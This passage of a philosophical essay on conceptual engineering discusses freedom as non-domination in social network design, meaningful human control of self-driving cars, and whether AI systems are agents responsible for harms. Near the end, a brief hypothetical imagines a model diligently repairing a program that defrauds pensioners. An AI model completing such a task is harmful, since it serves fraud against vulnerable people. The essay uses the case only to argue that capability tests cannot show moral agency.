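They try out the method on an imaginary non-profit that is building an alternative to Facebook or Twitter and whose stakeholders want it to respect users' freedom. On the *negative* conception, people are free if nothing external stands in their way, so the network should interfere as little as possible. On the *positive* conception, they are free if they can direct their own lives in their own interest, so the network should help them reach their goals.

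For the discovery phase, Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven assume that the function of calling people free is to indicate that they stand in a desirable relation to the powerful. They admit that this is simplistic, and they also assume that it is what the stakeholders wanted. They then argue that neither conception of freedom fulfils this function. Facebook could interfere massively in its users' lives but arguably refrains to a large extent, and a designer who aimed only at non-interference or self-direction would have no reason to change this imbalance of power.

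So they use freedom as *non-domination*, a conception from political philosophy that Philip Pettit and Quentin Skinner have defended and Jonne Maas has applied to technology companies. Its standard example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave is still unfree because the master could interfere at any time. They derive from this conception the norm that the network should be decentralised, and then turn that norm into a requirement to use blockchain or another decentralisation technique.

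The function assumed for the concept of freedom almost entirely determines the result. The negative conception would do well if the point of calling people free were to indicate how many options they have. The example instead assumes that the point is to describe their relation to the powerful, so a conception that defines freedom by that relation is bound to do best. The example uses neither Fricker's method nor a genealogy, so it illustrates the phases but does not test them.

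The step to decentralisation is weaker still. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven call it one way of translating freedom, but it isn't obvious that it removes domination. Veluwenkamp and colleagues locate the problem in *unaccountable* power. They cite Francis Fukuyama and colleagues, who compare the platforms' power to a loaded gun on a table, and they ask for checks and balances and for ways to contest decisions. A central platform could meet those demands if users could appeal to an independent body with the power to overturn its decisions. A decentralised network might not meet them, because the administrator of a small server may be able to ban members at will, and a group that controls most of a blockchain's computing power can keep other people's transactions out of the record. Having many servers makes it easier to leave, which limits an administrator's power, but only if users can take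 their contacts with them. Adopting this conception of freedom changes the engineers' brief, because they have to consider who *could* interfere, but they still have to find out which architecture would address that concern.

### Control of self-driving cars

Veluwenkamp applies the approach to self-driving cars in *Impactful Conceptual Engineering* (2025). According to van de Poel (2025), in *The distinction between generic and specific concepts and why it matters*, Veluwenkamp gives control two functions in this context, to reduce the risk people impose on others and to allow appropriate attributions of responsibility. Operational control fulfils them poorly. Veluwenkamp replaces it with *meaningful human control*, a term from the political debate about autonomous weapons that Filippo Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned into a theory in 2018. It has two conditions:

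- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant reasons of the person in control.
- *Tracing*: somebody involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts that they are responsible for its behaviour.

Himmelreich's conception requires outcomes to follow a person's orders, whereas the tracking condition requires them to follow a person's reasons. A car that slows down near a school because its designers and passengers care about children's safety could meet the tracking condition without anyone touching the brake. A person in the driver's seat with cruise control on may be physically able to intervene but not know when to. Veluwenkamp and colleagues conclude that being able to intervene is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control. They also apply the conditions to the whole system of people, rules and machines, so a car could fail them because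 its driver was poorly trained.

An engineer still has to turn "relevant reasons" into something a car can compute. In the propositions that accompany a Delft doctoral thesis, Suryana (2026) holds that this requires mechanisms for identifying the relevant people and quantifying their reasons, and that the car must track those reasons at every stage from perception to steering. Suryana also regards meaningful human control as a principle to guide design rather than an end-state. If so, it does not give engineers a requirement they can mark as met, which the bottom level of a value hierarchy is meant to provide.

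Another of Suryana's propositions is that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. This suggests that the two functions of control can favour different designs. The safest car might be one that its passengers cannot override and so stop watching, but they would then be poor candidates for responsibility. The rule "choose the conception that best fulfils the function" cannot settle such a conflict, so someone has to decide how much safety to give up for a clearer line of responsibility.

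### Can engineers install a concept?

Cappelen and others have asked how conceptual engineers could get anyone to adopt their proposals when they have little control over what words mean. This is known as the *implementation challenge*. Landes (2025), in *Conceptual engineering should be empirical*, observes that conceptual engineers have so far struggled to spread their concepts. According to van de Poel, Veluwenkamp's reply is to implement new concepts in specific contexts such as engineering design. A design team is small and works to a written specification, so changing what "control" means there is far easier than changing it in English.

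Designing cars around meaningful human control does more to reduce risk than to attribute responsibility. A car built to respond to human reasons can reduce risk even if nobody outside the company has heard of the concept. But it is people who attribute responsibility. If a court still reasons that whoever could have grabbed the wheel was in control, it may blame the driver whatever concept the designers used. In *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, Chalmers compares concepts with computer programs, saying that a concept is realised when people come to grasp it, as a program is when a computer runs it. By that standard, the carmaker has implemented the concept only among its engineers. Henne argues that one version of the implementation challenge is a problem only for philosophers who define concepts by what they represent, but that a practical challenge remains. Henne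 tries to meet it with ideas from the pragmatist John Dewey and from Robert Brandom's theory of inference. For cars, the practical challenge includes persuading legislators and judges as well as designers.

A concept built into a product may take hold too easily. In *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*, Queloz and Bieber argue that the ambition to remove the implementation challenge conflicts with liberal democratic politics, although they see good reasons for institutional control over concepts in professions that depend on coordinated innovation. That exception covers a team of engineers but not the users of a social network, who would live with its designers' idea of freedom without having had a chance to argue about it.

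### Concepts that nobody can design

Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven build on Ibo van de Poel's earlier work on translating values into requirements, but van de Poel thinks that the engineering metaphor fits only some concepts. A *specific* concept has a limited function in a particular practice, and professionals have often introduced it on purpose. A *generic* concept, such as control, serves many purposes in many practices. In control engineering, the concept helps people keep a system within bounds, as when a thermostat uses a room's temperature to adjust the heating. In political theory, it helps people judge whether citizens direct their government. Martha Nussbaum counts control over one's environment among the basic human capabilities. Concepts can be more or less specific, so "democratic control" is more specific than "control" and more generic than "democratic electoral control".

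Van de Poel gives four reasons why generic concepts are hard to design. They have no well-defined function by which to judge a new version. They are so closely tied to other concepts that nobody can redesign them in isolation. Their meaning is largely tacit and spread over many practices, beyond any engineer's control. And it is unclear who would have the authority to change them. A committee of doctors or astronomers has some standing to define a term for its own profession, but no profession has that standing for "liberty". Ronald Dworkin proposed an account of liberty that removed its conflict with justice, and Bernard Williams objected that this hid a real political disagreement. Van de Poel would leave such disputes to politics, and adds that it would be authoritarian for a government to try to settle them by redefining words.

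Van de Poel thinks that the designer of a specific concept can take neighbouring concepts as given, just as the designer of an electrical appliance takes the mains supply as given. This is only partly true of control in self-driving cars. The designer can keep the definition of responsibility and the principle that it requires control, but the redesign is meant to change whom people hold responsible.

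Jennifer Nado has suggested that people might be better off with several specific concepts than with one that serves many purposes badly. Van de Poel replies that generic concepts are indispensable because people can apply them to situations nobody foresaw, derive specific concepts from them, and use them to connect practices. People probably could not have begun to ask about control of a self-driving car without a general idea of control.

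Most of the design method survives this criticism, because its defenders had already limited its scope. Veluwenkamp and colleagues deny that the best conception in one context must be the best everywhere, and say that meaningful human control would be no use for deciding whether people control their own bodily movements. Van de Poel also accepts that meaningful human control is open to design, and suggests an extra phase in which people try out a new concept and adjust it. But he calls meaningful human control a new conception of control in one place and a specific concept in another, and by his own account rival conceptions of a concept compete, whereas specific concepts can coexist. Open-loop and closed-loop control can coexist, but operational and robust tracking control conflict, because an officer can be responsible for a strike under one and not under the other.

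The method is weakest at the top of the value hierarchy. A concept in a norm gets its function from the value above it, as control does from responsibility. The top value has no higher value to give it a function, and it is usually a generic concept, such as freedom. That is why Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven had to assume a function for freedom but had an obvious one for control. Freedom as non-domination is fairly generic by van de Poel's own test of use in many contexts, although he lists it among the specific concepts, which would make it safe to design. Pettit and Skinner proposed it as an ideal for whole political societies, and others have since applied it to medical care and immigration.

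For generic concepts, van de Poel recommends *intervention* in a wider conceptual repertoire. He compares this to trying to change a transport system, which already exists and which nobody controls, rather than to designing a car. His example is Haslanger's definition of "woman". Mark Pinder has argued that the definition failed if it was meant to change how people in general use the word, but that it can also be read as a tool for jolting them into noticing an injustice. Van de Poel adopts the second reading and calls the definition a social and political intervention that might eventually change the concept indirectly.

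Van de Poel says little about how to plan such an intervention or tell whether it has worked, so it is not yet a method comparable to the three phases. It is also unclear whether designers can limit themselves to changing specific concepts, since he allows that designing one may change generic concepts as a side effect. If millions of people travel in cars built for meaningful human control, their general idea of what it takes to be in control may change too. He calls for a political philosophy of conceptual intervention to address questions of power and legitimacy. It would have to cover carmakers who change people's concepts without intending to.

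## Should AI systems count as agents, and who is responsible for what they do?

Companies that build language models may be changing the concept of agency, much as carmakers may change the concept of control. The last of Hopster and Löhr's three cases comes from an early public dispute about these models. In spring 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Its signatories warned of "ever more powerful digital minds" that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. The DAIR Institute, a research group founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, replied that such language exaggerates what the systems can do and "misattributes agency", and that "accountability properly lies not with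 the artifacts but with their builders."

Hopster and Löhr read this reply as an allegation of conceptual misalignment, in which a concept seems to fit but works against its users' goals. People can call a chatbot an agent without hesitation, but because agents can usually answer for what they do, they may then blame the chatbot instead of the company. Hopster and Löhr add that developers could encourage this on purpose. They think the case supports keeping a human-centred conception of agency, so that people can hold developers accountable.

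The letter is an awkward example of the problem. In the passage that Hopster and Löhr quote, the signatories call the systems "minds", not agents, and accuse the labs of running an out-of-control race. They wanted the labs to stop, which makes sense only if they thought the labs were responsible for what they were building. So people can use the language that DAIR objects to and still hold the developers responsible.

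### From agency to responsibility

The inference from "the model is an agent" to "its builders are not accountable" assumes that agents are responsible for what they do, and that a responsible machine would leave its makers with no responsibility. Hopster and Löhr themselves doubt the first assumption. They write that agency may not be enough for responsibility, which arguably also takes a human-like capacity to respond to reasons, and that the AI systems of the time lacked this capacity. A cat that knocks over a vase is an agent of some kind, but nobody thinks it is culpable.

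Treating an AI system as an agent does not by itself shift responsibility from its makers to the machine. Himmelreich and Köhler (2022), in *Responsible AI Through Conceptual Engineering*, borrow an example from Sven Nyholm in which an adult and a child rob a bank. The adult starts the robbery and then stays in the background, while the child does most of the work and badly hurts a bystander. The adult deserves blame for the injury, even if the child is an agent.

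Hopster and Löhr argue more convincingly that if people treat a system as the agent that caused a harm, and the system lacks what it takes to be responsible, they may find no one to hold responsible. They think a working set of concepts should not allow this. But whether the developers are responsible depends on what they knew, could have predicted and could control, and calling the system an object rather than an agent changes none of these.

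Anyone who wants developers held accountable therefore has a reason to reject the inference from "it is an agent" to "its makers are not responsible", but not to deny that the system is an agent. There could still be a case for avoiding the word "agent" in public if hearing it makes jurors or voters more willing to excuse companies, but Hopster and Löhr offer no evidence that it does.

DAIR may also be asking for something less than blame. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* follows Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci in separating culpability (moral blame and legal liability) from accountability, which is hard to establish when nobody can explain what a system did. A company can owe the public an explanation of its model's behaviour even if none of its staff did anything wrong.

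### Rival conceptions of agency

People use the concept of agency for more than assigning blame. To predict a chess program's next move, for example, it helps to think of the program as trying to win. A conception designed only to protect accountability leaves out such uses, and other philosophers have proposed broader conceptions.

In an abstract for the 2022 workshop *Conceptual Engineering and Socially Disruptive Technologies*, Valeria Martino tried to make sense of people and robots acting together. She suggested that an agent could be anyone or anything able to use information to achieve a purpose, however little it understands. This definition would cover language models, but arguably thermostats too, so it is little help in deciding which machines should be treated differently.

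Klaudia Klonowska and Sadjad Soltanzadeh wanted to stop defining agents by their capacities. Machines keep acquiring capacities that only humans used to have, and people who work with machines may lose their own skills or defer to the machine's advice. Requiring a human "in the loop" can therefore achieve very little. They instead define an agent as anything that has an impact on its context, and the greater the impact, the greater the agency. By this definition, a commander whose role is to press a button has less agency than the AI system that gathers the data and works out how serious a threat is.

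The example fairly describes nominal supervision. But storms have an impact too, so the definition needs a further condition to exclude them, and capacities are the obvious candidates. Responsibility also can't be proportional to agency in this sense, because commanders could then reduce their own share by leaving more of the work to the machine, which is the outcome DAIR feared.

Van de Poel tentatively suggests separating the concepts. Computer scientists who discuss an artificial agent mean something quite different from moral philosophers who discuss a human one, so perhaps they should speak of "artificial agency" and "human agency", or even find another word for the artificial kind. This would keep people from confusing the two. Van de Poel sees some truth in this but still thinks that people need the general concept of agency, just as they need a general concept of control.

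Separating human from artificial agency also sorts agents by origin, whereas responsibility depends on what an agent can do. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, point out that corporations and states are artificial too, and many philosophers think people can properly blame a corporation. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks instead divide agents by ability. A *minimal agent* has states such as beliefs, desires or intentions, and can reason, decide and act on its own. A *moral agent* can also recognise moral reasons and act on them, which they call moral control. Their working assumption is that autonomous machines are minimal agents and corporations are moral ones. This distinction meets DAIR's concern without denying that machines are agents, because only moral agents are candidates for blame.

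### The responsibility gap

If the machine cannot be blamed, it may seem that nobody can. Andreas Matthias raised this problem in 2004 about machines that learn. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* summarises his argument that people can legitimately blame someone for a bad outcome only if that person could to some extent predict and control it, and that machine learning can make both very difficult. The result is a responsibility gap. Matthias did not call for giving up such machines, because he thought their tasks were too complicated for machines with fixed programs. Sparrow, who found the same gap in autonomous weapons, concluded that armies should not use them.

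Himmelreich and Köhler describe the hardest version of the case, in which the developers built and tested the system carefully and nobody intended the harm or could have foreseen it. Such a harm still seems different from an earthquake, because people designed the system, chose to use it and benefited from it. Himmelreich and Köhler also worry that officials who leave decisions to AI could escape democratic accountability, and that mistrust could delay technology that would save lives.

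Other philosophers doubt that AI is special in this respect. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, use evidence from the cognitive sciences to argue that individual humans also have trouble knowing what they are doing and controlling it. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) attributes the problem to how people think about responsibility rather than to any advanced technology. If this is right, a standard of control strict enough to excuse everyone involved with an AI system might also excuse much ordinary human conduct, which suggests the standard is too strict.

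### Redesigning responsibility

Himmelreich and Köhler propose asking which conception of responsibility people ought to use, rather than whether responsibility gaps exist. They draw the debate as a flow chart, with questions about whether responsibility requires agency, whether AI systems have agency, whether responsibility requires control over the outcome or only some looser connection to it, and whether any human has that connection. Every route to a verdict passes through at least one question about what a concept means. They would answer these questions by comparing how well rival conceptions serve the functions of responsibility.

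They try this out on two conceptions. On the one they attribute to Matthias and Sparrow, a responsible person must have *strong control*, which roughly means being able to make the system follow their plans. On the other, which comes from Nyholm, it is enough to start, supervise and manage the machine's work, much as a parent looks after a small child. Himmelreich and Köhler list six functions and argue that supervision can serve each of them:

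| Function | What it allows people to do | Why supervision may be enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ledger | Evaluate a person by their conduct | People already judge one another for habits and unintended omissions |
| Answerability | Identify who must explain and justify an outcome | Having to answer is part of being a supervisor |
| Communication and education | Teach and affirm moral norms | The supervisor can pass the lesson on by training the system |
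| Desert | Decide what blame, punishment or reward is just | People can deserve blame for outcomes they did not strongly control |
| Incentive | Encourage better behaviour | The supervisor is best placed to improve the system |
| Compensation | Decide who pays for damage | Payment can be due without control or fault |

Supervision also leaves no gap, so Himmelreich and Köhler think it compares well with strong control.

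The argument about desert is the doubtful one. It relies on the example of the bank robbery and on that of a machine whose only function is to create a small chance of killing someone whenever a person presses a button. In both examples, the person did something wrong at the outset. In the hard case, the developers were careful and meant no harm, so the examples do not show that they deserve punishment. Himmelreich and Köhler add that philosophers could also revise the concept of desert. But if philosophers may revise responsibility to avoid gaps and then revise desert to match, it is hard to see what could count against punishing a careful engineer. Treating the absence of gaps as an advantage also assumes that somebody ought to be responsible, which a defender of gaps would dispute.

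The argument about incentives assumes that the person who uses the system also trains it. With a commercial chatbot, the company does the training, so by Himmelreich and Köhler's own reasoning, the incentive should fall mainly on the company. This supports DAIR's conclusion about builders and leaves open whether the model is an agent.

It is also unclear what a redesign of responsibility would change. Löhr asked in 2024 what method conceptual engineering is when philosophers apply it to AI, and van de Poel cites him on the lack of agreement about what conceptual engineers are trying to engineer. Hopster and Löhr list candidates including the meanings of words, information in people's minds, and the inferences that speakers are entitled to make. Himmelreich and Köhler stay neutral, but the choice matters for their proposal. Changing only the meaning of "responsible" does not show that it is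 fair to punish anyone. Someone who wants people to infer "they may be punished" from "they supervised it" is proposing a new rule for how to treat supervisors, and has to defend it as they would a new law.

### Control gaps

In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) deny that there are responsibility gaps. They argue that either a harm is blameless or the blame falls indirectly on designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators. Their model for indirect blame is the drunk driver, who could not control the car properly at the moment of the crash but could have decided earlier not to drive.

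When a machine causes harm, someone other than its operator may have been at fault earlier. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish operators, who contribute directly to what an artificial agent does, from *enablers*, who design, build, maintain or regulate it. In their example, a worker at an industrial plant is injured because safety officers and managers failed to introduce crucial safety measures. The machine's operators have an excuse, but the safety officers and managers do not. People who set up an artificial agent to do wrong so that they can escape blame are likewise to blame for setting it up. Developers therefore cannot shed responsibility by calling a model an agent, though they might persuade others that they have.

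Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, but no human being can be blamed. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. They conclude that fitting blame must be possible to attribute, so the two parts of the definition cannot both be true.

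This does not quite follow, because the definition only rules out blaming *human* beings. If the artificial agent is a moral agent, as a corporation may be, people can blame the agent itself and both halves are true. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say elsewhere in the paper that blaming such an agent would close the gap. Their argument therefore works only for minimal agents. It also does not affect Himmelreich's 2019 definition, on which there is a gap when nobody is responsible for what a minimal agent did, but a human who had done the same would have been. They object to that definition on other grounds, saying that a machine without moral agency is more like a young child than an adult, and that it is not puzzling that young children are not to blame.

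They think the real problem is a *control gap*. A moral agent has a control gap when it responds to moral reasons less well than it should. A minimal agent cannot respond to them at all, so it has one when it fails to imitate such responses well enough. A driverless car cannot care about a child who runs into the road, but engineers can make it brake as if it did. The control needed depends on the risk to others. A sober driver with the sun in their eyes may have a blameless accident, but a drunk driver exposes people to a morally unacceptable risk. The acceptable risk may be lower for machines, because people forgive some human weaknesses that engineers need not build in.

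Enablers have a duty to close the control gaps of machines. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list four ways to do this: making the machine a moral agent, giving people meaningful human control over it, safety engineering, and social control. Their approach focuses more on what people can do before an accident than on what happens afterwards. Even a machine that poses an acceptable risk will eventually hurt someone, and on this account there may be nobody to blame. The victim may still want an explanation and compensation. Himmelreich and Köhler's list provides for both, and neither requires blame, so the two approaches are more useful together.

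*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (Veluwenkamp, 2025) treats "responsibility gap" as a defective concept and replaces it with two more precise ones. An *epistemic responsibility gap* is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame. A *control misalignment* is a fault in how control is distributed, and is unrelated to the conceptual misalignment that Hopster and Löhr describe. Separating the two problems is useful because they need different remedies. Better records of who decided what would help investigators find the person to blame, but would not give anyone more control. Epistemic gaps may also be common if Kiener is right, in *AI and Responsibility*, that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a shortage. When many engineers, managers and regulators share responsibility for a harm, it can be hard to establish what each of them did.

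### What present systems can do

Hopster and Löhr's remark that AI systems lacked responsiveness to reasons concerned the models of 2023. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take skilled humans. In a March 2025 study, largely of software tasks, METR found that this length was about an hour for the best models and had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newer models can complete considerably longer tasks.

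A system that finishes work of this length generally has to notice when an approach is failing and try another. This is a practical kind of responsiveness to reasons, and it makes these systems hard to class with hammers. Under Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's definition of a minimal agent, the main remaining doubt is whether the systems have beliefs and intentions or only behave as if they did. Completing longer tasks will not resolve that doubt, which also divides the behaviourist and intention-centred conceptions of love.

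METR's results do not show that the systems are moral agents. A model might spend days repairing a program that defrauds pensioners, and a test of software skill would count the repair as a success. A moral agent would have to recognise the fraud as a reason to stop and act on it, so evidence of moral agency has to come from cases in which moral reasons conflict with the task. Even then, someone must decide how reliably a system has to respond to such reasons to count as a moral agent, and measurement alone cannot settle this. Whether future models could qualify also depends on how Hopster and Löhr's phrase "human-like" is interpreted. They may qualify if a system only has to respond as a human would, but better performance will never be enough if it has to work as a human mind does.

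Denying that AI systems are agents is therefore a risky way to protect accountability, because developers would gain an excuse as soon as a model met the standard for agency. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* offers a firmer basis. It traces responsibility gaps to how people structure delegation and holds that responsibility remains human. Even a model that understood moral reasons could not serve every function on Himmelreich and Köhler's list. It might explain its decision to a victim, but it could not pay damages unless the law allowed it to own property, whereas the company that trained it could pay them.
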